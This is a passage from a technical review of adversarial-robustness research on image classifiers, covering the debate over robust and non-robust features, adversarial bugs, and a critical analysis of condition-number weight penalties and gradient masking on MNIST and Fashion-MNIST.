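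With random targets, this classifier got 23.5% of ordinary test images right, compared with 10% for guessing. Part of the 63.3% accuracy that Ilyas and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 could therefore come from robust features. Robust features may contribute more than the classifier's result suggests, since a deep network can compute some that a linear classifier cannot. Goh compares the 23.5% with a total of 88%, but that appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure. With fixed targets, the classifier got only 6.81%, worse than guessing, because the robust features then point to the wrong class. Goh concluded that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the 43.7% accuracy in the fixed-target experiment. Engstrom and colleagues, writing for the original team, agreed that random targets allow robust features to leak.

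Goh's other comment asked what a useful, non-robust feature might look like. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, studied linear features for telling trucks from frogs in CIFAR-10. Such a feature is a weighted sum of pixel values, with weights a, rescaled to have variance 1. Under an attack with ℓ2 budget ε, its usefulness is

E[ y · f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖₂ / s

where s is the standard deviation of the weighted sum before rescaling. The first term is the feature's ordinary usefulness, and the second is the amount an attacker can remove. Features are therefore fragile if they lie along directions in which images vary little. When Goh plotted the principal directions of the data, none was both useful and non-robust. The directions made of fine detail were less robust than the others, but they were also worse at predicting the label.

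A useful, non-robust feature can still arise as the sum of many such directions. Suppose 100 fragile directions each have a correlation of only 0.1 with the label, and their errors are independent. Their sum has a correlation of about 0.71 with the label. Such a feature would be hard to find in a picture because no single direction predicts the label well.

Goh also showed that a mixture of a robust, useful direction and a fragile, useless one satisfies the formal definition of a useful, non-robust feature. Engstrom and colleagues accepted this but replied that the fixed-target experiment rules out such mixtures as an explanation of their results. They said that finding a better definition remains an open problem.

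### Adversarial examples that teach a new network nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, looked for adversarial examples that do not use features of the data at all. An ordinary targeted attack changes an image x with label y so that a network f assigns it to a target class t. Nakkiran added a second goal, which was that ten other networks f₁ to f₁₀, trained on the same task from different starting weights, should go on giving the correct label. The attack searches within the budget for the image x′ that minimises

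L(f, x′, t) + average over i of L(fᵢ, x′, y)

The second term discourages changes that would also push the other networks towards the target class. Nakkiran tested the resulting examples on a newly trained network that was not used in the attack, and also used them to repeat the fixed-target relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues. All the networks were ResNet-18s, and the data were CIFAR-10.

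| Attack | Fools the attacked network | Transfers to a new network | Trained on relabelled images: correct label | Trained on relabelled images: shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Modified, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Modified, ℓ2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

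The modified attack succeeded almost as often as PGD, but its examples hardly ever fooled a new network. A network trained on them learned the shifted labels from the visible content of the images and almost never gave the correct label. These examples are adversarial bugs, which exploit quirks of one trained network. Adversarial bugs exist for nearly every image at the usual ℓ∞ budget, so the share of adversarial examples that use features depends on how the attacker searches for them.

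Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had never meant to rule out bugs as a cause. In a list of "non-claims", they stated that adversarial vulnerability can also come from overfitting to a finite training set or from the high dimension of the data. They argued that fixing such bugs would not be enough, because attackers could still flip useful features. They also thought Nakkiran's results supported their account of transfer, because a new network could learn nothing useful from the examples that did not transfer.

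Part of their reply fits Nakkiran's numbers less well. They pointed out that networks trained on their own fixed-target set gave the correct label more often than the shifted one, and so relied more on non-robust features than on robust ones. When Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary PGD and an ℓ∞ budget, the network gave the shifted label 40.4% of the time and the correct one 23.7%. The non-robust features were still useful, but this network did not rely on them more than on the robust ones.

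Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no non-robust features, by any reasonable definition based on the geometry of the data. Every image is either all white (pixel value 1) or all black (−1), with random noise of up to 0.1 in each pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A classifier based on overall brightness can withstand any ℓ∞ change of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to flip its prediction on almost every test image.

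After a single pass through the data, the same network was still robust. Nakkiran argues that training finds the right boundary early on, but fitting the mislabelled images later requires the output to change over very short distances, which means a large Lipschitz constant. This vulnerability comes from the function the network learned, which fits the weight-based explanation, although the experiment did not measure condition numbers. The data also matter. Engstrom and colleagues noted that networks trained on these images do not become vulnerable without label errors or overfitting.

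### Measuring the share

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* turns Nakkiran's use of several networks into a score for individual adversarial examples. For each attacked network, the study trained four more with the same architecture, data and training procedure but different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Let f̃(x) be the average of the four networks' output probabilities for an image x. The score for an adversarial example x′ made from x is

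JS( f̃(x), f̃(x′) ) / ρ

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divisor ρ is the average distance between the outputs for two unmodified images, one from the original class and one from the attacker's target class. A score of 1 means that the change affects the other networks as much as replacing the image with a real member of the target class. A score near 0 means that their outputs hardly change, and the study counts the example as an adversarial bug.

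The study attacked an ordinary ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD at several ℓ∞ budgets and scored the attacks that succeeded.

| Measure | Budget 1/255 | Budget 3/255 | Budget 5/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy | 66.5% | 3.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.01 | 23.1% | 14.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Successful attacks scoring below 0.05 | 51.4% | 32.3% | 10.4% | 0.1% |
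| Successful attacks scoring below 0.10 | 64.3% | 39.6% | 14.5% | 0.2% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, almost every successful attack changed something that the other networks also respond to. At 1/255, between a quarter and two thirds of the successful attacks were bugs, depending on the cut-off. The study treats bugs and feature-based examples as the ends of a continuous range, so no single cut-off is correct. The share of bugs also fell with larger budgets on SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. With a cut-off of 0.10, it went from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

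The study concludes that bugs often need a smaller change than features, and that gradient attacks tend to find features once the budget is large enough. The percentages measure what PGD finds, not how many adversarial examples exist. With a budget of 8/255, PGD found almost no bugs, but Nakkiran's attack produced non-transferring examples 98.6% of the time with the same budget, though on a different ResNet.

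Adversarially trained networks show the same problem. At 5/255, 42.8% of the successful attacks on such a network scored below 0.10, about three times the share for the ordinary network, but far fewer attacks succeeded. Bugs occurred on roughly 4% of all test images for the adversarially trained network and 14% for the ordinary one, which supports the study's claim that adversarial training protects against bugs as well as feature flipping. At 8/255, the adversarially trained network has the higher share, roughly 10% compared with 0.2%, because PGD has almost stopped finding bugs in the ordinary network.

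### Does transfer between seeds identify a feature?

The score depends on the assumption that networks trained from different seeds learn the same predictive features but have different quirks. The study checked this in two ways, first by repeating Nakkiran's experiment. Networks trained on relabelled adversarial examples that do not transfer classified 7.8% of ordinary test images correctly with fixed targets and 11.3% with random targets, compared with 33.4% and 62.0% for ordinary adversarial examples. The random-target result is more informative because, with fixed targets, a network can reduce its training loss by learning to match robust features to the wrong labels. With random targets, robust features are almost useless for predicting the new label, so the network had to learn from the attacker's changes or memorise the images, and its test accuracy was barely better than guessing.

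The other check used random changes to the images. During training, the networks had seen images flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and altered in colour, so they should have learned features that survive these changes. The study made adversarial examples at a budget of 16/255 and then applied the same changes to them. Of the ordinary PGD examples, 95.1% kept the attacker's label. Of the examples built not to transfer, only 3.9% kept it, and 85.7% went back to the correct label. The two kinds of example therefore differ in how often the attacker's label survives these changes, a property that the score does not use.

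These checks compare extreme cases, and the assumption can still fail in both directions for the examples in between. Networks with the same architecture and training set could share a quirk. For example, two networks that fitted the same wrong labels might be vulnerable around the same images, and the score would count this as a feature. In the other direction, an image close to one network's decision boundary may need only a small shift in a real feature to cross it. The other networks would barely respond to that shift, so the score would count it as a bug. This second error is most likely at the smallest budgets, where the measured share of bugs is highest. The study adds that the assumption probably fails for architectures whose results vary a lot between training runs.

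### A training method that removes bugs and leaves features

If bugs and features are separate weaknesses, a change in training might affect one without the other. The study tested this with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights w whose loss stays low when the weights themselves change slightly:

minimise over w: E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(w + v, x, y) ]

The formula resembles adversarial training, but the worst-case change v applies to the weights rather than the image. Earlier researchers found that this method gives some robustness to small attacks without lowering clean accuracy, and suggested that it makes networks learn more robust features.

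On CIFAR-10, sharpness-aware minimisation raised robust accuracy from 66.5% to 79.1% at 1/255 and from 3.7% to 7.5% at 3/255, but gave no benefit at 8/255. The share of successful attacks scoring below 0.10 fell from 64.3% to 27.8% at 1/255 and from 39.6% to 16.2% at 3/255. On SVHN, attacks scoring below 0.10 almost disappeared.

To test whether the features themselves had become more robust, the study used gradients from the other networks to find the smallest change that fooled the attacked network. The average ℓ∞ size of this change was 0.013 (a little over 3/255) with both ordinary training and sharpness-aware minimisation, and 0.051 (about 13/255) with adversarial training. Sharpness-aware minimisation had therefore removed many of the bugs without making the features more robust.

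Plots of the loss around individual adversarial examples fit this result. Bugs lay in narrow dips, where a small random change to the image steeply raised the loss for the attacker's label. The loss around feature-based examples was about as flat as around ordinary images. The experiment changed only the search for weights, not the dataset, so some of the vulnerability at small budgets depends on which weights training finds. This does not show that ill-conditioning is responsible, because the flatness of the loss and the condition number of a weight matrix are different properties.

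### Why robustified images give so little robustness

Bugs might also explain why ordinary training on the robustified images of Ilyas and colleagues gives much less robustness than adversarial training. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, suspected that weak attacks had inflated even the modest robustness reported earlier. They trained a ResNet-18 on robustified CIFAR-10 images and attacked it at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. Its robust accuracy was about 18% under 1,000 steps of PGD but below 4% under AutoAttack. They concluded that vulnerability may not come from the data alone.

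Their own further tests weaken the case against the original result. When they varied the random changes applied to training images, accuracy under ℓ2 AutoAttack rose from 8.24% with no changes to 19.49% with flips and crops. If the budget was 0.5, as in their main tests, 19.49% is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD, and weak attacks would explain little of the original ℓ2 result. The robustness is small and depends heavily on details of training.

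*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* finds a different reason for the gap. The robust accuracy of its network trained on robustified images fell from 42.2% at 3/255 to 2.0% at 8/255. Most of the successful attacks at 8/255 changed features that other networks trained on the same images also used. Only 9.6% of these attacks scored below 0.10, whereas their scores should have been near zero if robustifying the images had removed the non-robust features and left only bugs to exploit.

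The study then built the robustified set again, using the network trained on robustified images to select the features. The new images looked mostly like the random pictures from which the optimisation had started, as do images made with an ordinary network. Images made with an adversarially trained network show recognisable objects of the labelled class. The network trained on robustified images had therefore returned to using non-robust features, even though its training images were made with a robust network.

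According to the study, this can happen because a robust feature may consist of many useful non-robust ones. A robustified picture of a cat shows a recognisable ear, but it also contains the small details that make up the ear, and ordinary training can rely on the details alone. A dataset therefore does not determine which features a network will use. Explaining the gap no longer requires the second kind of weakness that Li and colleagues proposed, and the robustness gained from robustified images can't be used to measure how much of a network's vulnerability comes from non-robust features.

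### Fragile details in visible patterns

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) tested whether non-robust features are part of larger visible patterns or are separate statistical accidents of a dataset, such as a faint texture left by a camera. They trained networks on images relabelled as in the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues, so that non-robust features pointed to the correct class. They then tested these networks on robustified test images, in which only robust features should be informative. A network that had learned only separate accidents should do no better than guessing on these images.

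With random targets, the networks got 21% to 23% on robustified CIFAR-10 images, depending on the robustness of the network used to make the images. With fixed targets, where leaked robust features can only lower the score, they got 11% to 14%, a small improvement on the 10% expected from guessing. The fixed-target effect was clearer on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where the networks got 22% to 24% and guessing gives 11%. Springer and colleagues also predicted from their hypothesis that adversarial examples made for robust networks would transfer better than those made for ordinary ones, and confirmed it.

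Robustified images still contain non-robust features, so another possible explanation for these accuracies is that the networks recognised fragile details that the robustification was supposed to remove. Accuracy alone cannot show whether those details are parts of the visible pattern, as Springer and colleagues proposed, or unrelated textures that the optimisation carried over.

Kim, Lee and Ro (2021), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, instead looked for non-robust features inside an adversarially trained network. They added random noise to each unit in its last convolutional layer. For every image, they adjusted the amount of noise per unit so that the network could still predict the label. They classed units that tolerated a lot of noise as robust and those that tolerated little as non-robust, then passed only one group at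 a time to the rest of the network.

For a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the robust units alone gave 99.87% accuracy on clean images and 99.38% under PGD. The non-robust units gave 34.82% and 20.64%. The complete network classified only 79.73% of the clean images correctly. The robust units scored higher partly because the procedure uses each image's correct label to choose them, so their 99% accuracy does not show how well a network could do with robust features without the correct labels.

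Kim and colleagues also generated pictures that show what each group of units responds to. Both groups produced patterns that people could recognise. For adversarial examples, the pictures from the non-robust units resembled the class the network wrongly chose. This agrees with the idea that non-robust features are connected to visible ones, but it relies on people's judgement of what the pictures look like.

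### Are the features useful only to classifiers?

Ilyas and colleagues used supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled images, in all their experiments. Li and colleagues argued that a real feature of an image should also help networks that learn in other ways. They tried three kinds of self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. In contrastive learning, the network learns to give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same picture. In masked image modelling, it fills in hidden patches, and in diffusion, it removes added noise. After training, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on its internal representation.

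They did this with robustified images and with the corresponding non-robust images, which were made by matching the activations of an ordinary network. They measured relative usefulness, which is the test accuracy divided by the accuracy the same method reaches when it learns from the original images. The second dataset, Tiny-ImageNet, is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Learning method | CIFAR-10, robustified | CIFAR-10, non-robust | Tiny-ImageNet, robustified | Tiny-ImageNet, non-robust |
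|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 0.880 | 0.914 | 0.880 | 0.645 |
| Contrastive | 0.791 | 0.433 | 0.775 | 0.074 |
| Masked image modelling | 0.896 | 0.307 | 0.691 | 0.134 |
| Diffusion | 0.831 | 0.512 | 0.861 | 0.141 |

The non-robust images worked slightly better than the robustified ones for supervised learning on CIFAR-10, but much worse for every other method. Li and colleagues call non-robust features shortcuts specific to one way of learning. When the non-robust images came from a contrastive network instead, another contrastive network trained on them reached 60.02% accuracy, but a supervised one reached only 18.71%. Training on robustified images did not make the self-supervised networks robust. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, they all stayed below 3% accuracy, about the same as after training on ordinary images.

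Adversarial examples also transferred well between supervised networks with different architectures but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture was the same. This divide depends partly on the attack's objective. An attack that used the full contrastive objective reduced classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simpler objective, which just pushes the altered image's representation away from the original's, reduced it to 33.20%, and an attack on the classification loss itself reduced it to 0.78%.

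Self-supervised networks might ignore a feature that predicts the label because the feature is too faint. In the non-robust images, the visible content comes from a random picture, and the informative part is a change with an ℓ2 norm of at most 0.5. Reproducing so small a change does little to reduce the training error of a network that learns to fill in hidden patches. Using it can greatly reduce the training error of a supervised network, because nothing else in the image predicts the label.

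The causal claim about classifiers is that networks trained to predict labels rely on fragile patterns, which attackers flip. This requires only that the patterns predict the labels of new images, which they do. It does not require a diffusion model to learn them. The results do count against the broader claim that non-robust features are so much a part of the data that any learner will depend on them. They also narrow the explanation of transfer, since two networks must have learned in similar ways, as well as from the same dataset, to share their vulnerabilities.

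### Errors on unmodified images

If networks rely on fragile patterns, these patterns should sometimes point to the wrong class even without an attacker. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such cases among ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with one adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 1. The ordinary network alone was right on 10.00% of the images, and the robust network alone on 4.28%. The difference, 5.72 percentage points, is the ordinary network's advantage in clean accuracy. If fragile patterns explain these differences, they sometimes cause errors but help more often than they hurt, as the definition of a useful feature requires.

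Zhang and colleagues call the 4.28% the jammed set, and they tested whether fine detail was causing the errors. When they filtered out the finest detail, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, up from none. The same filter reduced its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on images that both networks had classified correctly. They then combined the fine detail from jammed images with the coarse content of other images. The ordinary network gave the combined image the jammed image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases, so the detail rarely misled the network outside the image it came from.

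Very small changes to the images also moved them in and out of the set. After the team cropped 2% from the edges and resized the images, 738 of the 2,140 jammed images left the set and 873 others joined. When the sets came from two different architectures, typically fewer than 15% of the images in either set were in both.

Some of this turnover would probably occur without any difference in robustness. Two ordinary networks trained from different seeds also disagree about some images, and an image close to a decision boundary may change class after any small alteration. A network's accuracy on a set made up entirely of its own errors starts at 0%, so changes in its predictions can raise it but not lower it. The filtering result, a rise from 0% to 31.8%, is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that fine detail causes the errors.

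Zhang and colleagues attribute these errors to non-robust features, but by the tests used for adversarial examples, many look more like bugs. They seldom recur across architectures, a slight crop often removes them, and the fine detail that causes them loses its effect in another image. Ilyas and colleagues, by contrast, detected patterns that a new network could learn from thousands of altered images and use to classify photographs outside its training data.

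## How could ill-conditioned weights make a network vulnerable?

Adversarial bugs depend on the weights that one network happened to learn. Singh and colleagues propose that the fault in those weights is a large condition number κ in the layers' weight matrices. They start from the view of Goodfellow and colleagues that networks are vulnerable because they behave almost linearly. They then use a standard bound from numerical linear algebra to analyze how much a single linear layer can magnify a small change.

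### The bound for one layer

Let z = Wx be a layer's output for the input x, before the layer adds its constant vector. If an attacker changes the input by δx, then z changes by δz = W·δx. The matrix stretches this change by at most its largest singular value:

‖δz‖ ≤ σ_max · ‖δx‖

If W is invertible, it also stretches the original input by at least its smallest singular value:

‖z‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖x‖

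Dividing the first inequality by the second gives the bound:

‖δz‖ / ‖z‖ ≤ κ(W) · ‖δx‖ / ‖x‖, where κ(W) = σ_max / σ_min

The relative change of the output is therefore at most κ times the relative change of the input. *Lipschitz Constant Meets Condition Number* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to networks with most of their weights removed, and adds that the relative change of the output is at least 1/κ times that of the input. When κ = 1, the two relative changes are equal.

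The matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal has κ = 30 and turns the input (0, 1) into (0, 0.1). If an attacker adds 0.01 to the first number of the input, the input changes by 1% of its length and the output changes by 0.03, or 30% of its length. The relative change grows by a factor of 30, the maximum for this κ. For the input (1, 1), the same change is about 0.7% of the input's length and 1.0% of the output's, so the relative change grows by a factor of only 1.4. For (1, 0), it does not grow at all.

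The matrix magnifies the relative change in its input by the full factor of κ only when the input lies along the direction the matrix stretches least and the change lies along the direction it stretches most. An attacker chooses the change but not the original image, so a large κ is dangerous only if real inputs lie mostly along weakly stretched directions. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether real inputs lie along those directions.

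### Layers that are not square

An invertible matrix has to be square, and most weight matrices are not. The two networks that Singh and colleagues tested, described below, have seven weight matrices between them, and only one is square.

If a layer has fewer outputs than inputs, some changes to its input have no effect on its output. The first layer of one of the paper's networks has 784 inputs and 256 outputs, so there are at least 528 perpendicular directions in which changing the image doesn't change z. An input made up entirely of such directions gives z = 0, and any change from zero is infinitely large in relative terms, so no finite κ can make the bound hold for every input to this layer.

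*Robust low-rank training via approximate orthonormal constraints* (Savostianova, Ceruti and colleagues, 2023) uses the pseudo-inverse to define κ for matrices that ignore some input directions. This makes κ the largest singular value divided by the smallest nonzero one. The bound then holds for inputs with no component in the ignored directions. Ordinary images usually have such a component, which increases ‖x‖ but not ‖z‖, so the bound can fail for them.

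For a convolutional layer, Singh and colleagues write the weights of each filter as one column of a matrix and use the κ of that matrix. This κ describes the layer's effect on a single patch of the image. The κ for the whole image can be different because neighbouring patches overlap.

The bound also leaves out the margin, which a large relative change in a hidden layer may or may not close.

### ReLU between layers

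To extend the bound to a whole network f, Savostianova and colleagues define cond(f) as the largest factor by which f can increase the relative size of a very small change. They prove that for a network with L layers and activation functions s₁ to s_L,

cond(f) ≤ cond(s₁) ⋯ cond(s_L) · κ(W₁) ⋯ κ(W_L)

Ill-conditioning can therefore compound across layers. Three layers with κ = 10 allow a factor of up to 1,000, before counting the activation functions. This bound is useful only if the activation functions have finite factors. Savostianova and colleagues list several that do, including tanh and leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small constant. Their list does not include ordinary ReLU, which Singh and colleagues used.

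ReLU can increase the relative size of a change without limit, even if every weight matrix has κ = 1. Suppose a layer produces (−1, 0.01), which ReLU turns into (0, 0.01). Adding 0.01 to the second number changes the vector by 1% before ReLU and by 100% after it. If the second number were 0.0001, the same addition would change the vector by 10,000% after ReLU. ReLU never increases the absolute size of a change, so it doesn't affect bounds based on the spectral norm.

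ReLU can also undo the good conditioning of the matrix before it. Behrmann, Dittmer and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Invariance and Robustness via Invertibility of ReLU-Networks*, use the fact that a ReLU network is exactly linear in a region around almost any input. Within the region, ReLU sets to zero the rows of W that belong to inactive units. Consider a layer with two inputs and three outputs whose matrix has the rows

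(0.707, 0.01), (0.707, −0.01) and (0, 0.9999)

The weight matrix's columns are orthonormal to within rounding, so its condition number κ is 1. For the input (1, −0.1), the third output is negative and ReLU sets it to zero, which effectively removes the third row. The two remaining rows are almost parallel, so the matrix they form has a κ of about 71.

ReLU can locally raise or lower a layer's condition number. Behrmann and colleagues computed singular values for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, using 50 test images. In the two layers where they compared the values before and after ReLU, it made them only slightly smaller. They attribute this to redundancy, because the layer had so many similar rows that losing some made little difference. In a narrower network, ReLU removed the smallest singular values of one layer, which lowered its condition number.

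### The penalty and its strength

To reduce κ, Singh and colleagues add a term to the training loss for each layer:

L_cond = λ (WᵀW − I)

Here I is the identity matrix, and W is the layer's weight matrix after ℓ2 normalisation. The diagonal entries of WᵀW are the squared lengths of the columns, and the other entries measure how far each pair of columns is from perpendicular. WᵀW equals I exactly when the columns are orthonormal. The formula gives a matrix, but a loss must be a single number, so the training code presumably sums the squared entries or does something similar.

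The normalisation affects what the penalty does, but the paper doesn't fully specify it. If it rescales each column to length one, the penalty depends only on the angles between columns, so the matrix with 3 and 0.1 on the diagonal would have no penalty, although its κ is 30. The penalty also can't reach zero if a matrix has more columns than rows, because the columns can't all be perpendicular. This is true of the first convolutional layer in the experiments, which has 32 filters with 25 weights each.

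The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. Singh and colleagues chose it separately for each layer, giving a larger λ to layers that had higher condition numbers during training. They also checked accuracy on validation images, because a large λ reduces it. They did not choose λ using adversarial accuracy on the test set, which was the result they wanted to measure.

### Results on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST

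The experiments used MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing in the same format. Network A has two convolutional layers of 32 and 64 filters, followed by two fully connected layers. Network B is fully connected, with two hidden layers of 256 units. Both use ReLU. The team trained each network in four ways, with ordinary training, with the penalty, with adversarial training at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and with both the penalty and adversarial training. For adversarial training they cite Goodfellow and colleagues, who used FGSM.

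Network A had the following accuracy on MNIST under FGSM.

| ℓ∞ budget | Ordinary | Penalty | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 94.9% | 96.4% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| 0.10 | 79.1% | 87.6% | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| 0.15 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 93.5% | 96.8% |
| 0.20 | 19.0% | 38.5% | 92.1% | 97.4% |
| 0.25 | 5.8% | 14.8% | 90.1% | 97.9% |
| 0.30 | 2.4% | 2.8% | 87.3% | 97.9% |

The penalty alone helped most at medium attack budgets, raising accuracy by 19.5 percentage points at 0.15, but it made almost no difference at 0.3. The gain at 0.15 looks large because accuracy falls steeply around that budget, so even a small increase in tolerance raises accuracy a lot. The network with the penalty had 67.5% accuracy at 0.15, and interpolating between the rows gives the ordinary network the same accuracy at about 0.12. The penalty therefore increased the budget the network could tolerate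 at that accuracy by roughly 0.03.

Network B was much less robust, but the pattern was similar. On MNIST at a budget of 0.075, the penalty raised its accuracy from 23.7% to 38.7%. At 0.15, accuracy was about 2% with or without the penalty. Gains on Fashion-MNIST were smaller. The largest for network A was about 6 points, from 21.3% to 27.4% at a budget of 0.1. Adding the penalty never lowered clean accuracy by more than about half a point.

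The team also used other attacks on the versions of network A trained ordinarily or with the penalty alone. The basic iterative method (BIM) repeats FGSM in small steps, much as PGD does. In the black-box attack, the attacker cannot see the target's weights. Starting from 150 test images, the attacker generates more images, queries the target for their labels and trains a substitute network on them. The attacker then makes adversarial examples for the substitute, which may also fool the target.

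| Attack on network A | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, penalty | Fashion-MNIST, ordinary | Fashion-MNIST, penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 0.10 | 79.1% | 87.6% | 21.3% | 27.4% |
| BIM, budget 0.10 | 20.5% | 46.4% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Black-box, budget 0.10 | 98.2% | 98.4% | 78.6% | 81.6% |
| FGSM, budget 0.15 | 48.0% | 67.5% | 6.6% | 10.1% |
| BIM, budget 0.15 | 0.7% | 3.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black-box, budget 0.15 | 96.9% | 97.7% | 69.2% | 74.6% |

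The penalty also helped against BIM, more than doubling accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.10. At 0.15, however, the penalised network's accuracy was only 3.2% under nine steps of BIM, compared with 67.5% under FGSM.

Black-box attacks don't use the target's gradients, so gradient masking in the target cannot directly block them. The penalty still raised accuracy under these attacks by up to about 8 points, from 35.1% to 43.2% on Fashion-MNIST at a budget of 0.3. But attacks built on the substitute model transferred poorly to the target. On MNIST at the same budget, the black-box attack left the ordinary network with 82.6% accuracy, while FGSM with access to the network's weights left it with 2.4%.

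Another attack, RAND+FGSM, takes a random step before the gradient step. At a budget of 0.2 on MNIST, the penalty raised accuracy from 41.7% to 61.8%. The paper gives the random step as 0.5, which is larger than any budget tested. It was probably 0.05. At a budget of 0.05, accuracy was almost the same as on clean images, which is what would happen if the random step used the whole budget.

### Signs of gradient masking

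Under FGSM, the accuracy of the network trained with both methods rose with the attack budget, from 96.6% at 0.10 to 97.9% at 0.30. Real robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget, because an attacker with a budget of 0.30 can make any change allowed at 0.10. FGSM must therefore have missed adversarial examples at the larger budgets.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, found two ways training can produce such results. First, networks trained at a single budget became robust only to that budget. Singh and colleagues trained at 0.3, where accuracy was highest. The second is label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to an image, so a network trained on FGSM examples can learn to infer the label from that change. Such networks can score higher on FGSM images than on clean ones. In an MNIST network from Goodfellow and colleagues,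 the effect was small but strongest at 0.3. Because of label leaking, Kurakin and colleagues advise against using FGSM to measure robustness.

A network can be accurate under a one-step attack and still have no robustness to an iterative one. Kurakin and colleagues trained an ImageNet classifier on one-step examples, and it classified 74.5% of them correctly at a budget of 8/255. An iterative attack with the same budget reduced its accuracy to 3.0%. Mądry and colleagues trained a wide CIFAR-10 network with FGSM, a one-step attack. Its accuracy was 95.1% under FGSM and 0.0% under PGD, an iterative attack. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, cites a finding that the robustness from one-step adversarial training came mainly from gradient masking.

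Singh and colleagues did not run BIM on either of their adversarially trained networks, so the rise from 87.3% to 97.9% at a budget of 0.3 could reflect real robustness, stronger masking or both. The comparison between ordinary training and the penalty alone is more reliable, because neither network had trained on FGSM examples and both were tested with BIM. But their BIM attack took at most nine steps from a single starting point, making it far weaker than AutoAttack. Settling whether orthonormality helps will require stronger tests of later penalties.

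### The condition numbers

Singh and colleagues also give the largest condition number of any layer in each network.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary | Penalty | Adversarial training | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, A | 17.6 | 3.7 | 121.8 | 23.5 |
| MNIST, B | 995.7 | 251.2 | 1,192.5 | 14.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST, A | 15.9 | 5.6 | 114.3 | 23.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST, B | 513.3 | 49.0 | 875.9 | 26.5 |

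The penalty lowered κ in every case. Adversarial training raised κ in all four cases, although it should have lowered κ if a large κ were the main cause of vulnerability. In network A on MNIST, adversarial training raised κ from 17.6 to 121.8 and accuracy under FGSM at a budget of 0.3 from 2.4% to 87.3%. The network with the lowest κ, 3.7, had only 2.8% accuracy at that budget. Even the network trained with both the penalty and adversarial training had a higher κ than the ordinary one.

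The results do fit a smaller role for κ, as one contributing factor. Adding the penalty to the same training method lowered κ and usually raised accuracy. For example, adding it to adversarial training reduced the κ of network B on MNIST from 1,192.5 to 14.9 and raised accuracy at a budget of 0.1 from 33.6% to 44.5%. But the results are also compatible with κ having no effect of its own, because the penalty may have changed other properties of the weights.

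If gradient masking made the network trained with FGSM look robust when it had little real robustness, its high κ would not count against the hypothesis. A better test is a network whose robustness survives strong attacks. Mądry and colleagues used PGD to train an MNIST network of nearly the same design as network A, and it kept 89.3% accuracy against 100 steps of PGD with 20 restarts at a budget of 0.3.

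The robust network's first layer used only 3 of its 32 filters, and each of these had a single non-zero weight. The layer's matrix therefore has at most three non-zero singular values. Under the usual definition, its smallest singular value is zero and its condition number κ is infinite, which contradicts the hypothesis. Under the pseudo-inverse definition, which leaves out zero singular values, κ might be small, which would agree with the hypothesis.

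This first layer keeps three copies of the image, each with a threshold that removes small changes to dark pixels. The constant added before ReLU creates the threshold, and no condition number depends on that constant. However, the thresholds alone did not make a network robust. When Mądry and colleagues built such features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image.

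Langenberg, Balda and colleagues (2019), in *On the Effect of Low-Rank Weights on Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, found a similar tendency using a different measure, the effective rank of each weight matrix. This is the sum of the matrix's singular values divided by the square root of the sum of their squares. It is highest when the singular values are all equal, as in an orthonormal matrix, and lowest when one value dominates. On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, adversarial training with either FGSM or PGD lowered the effective rank of some layers, moving them away from orthonormality.

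Langenberg and colleagues then added penalties that favour low-rank and sparse weights, nearly the opposite of what Singh and colleagues favour. This also made networks harder to fool, though less so than adversarial training did. More equal singular values therefore can't explain why both kinds of penalty work. The low-rank and sparsity penalties also shrink the weights, which could be why they help. Low rank isn't a reliable sign of robustness either. *Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) found that raising the effective rank during adversarial training improved robust accuracy, while lowering it gave worse results than raising it.

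### Large changes that leave the prediction intact

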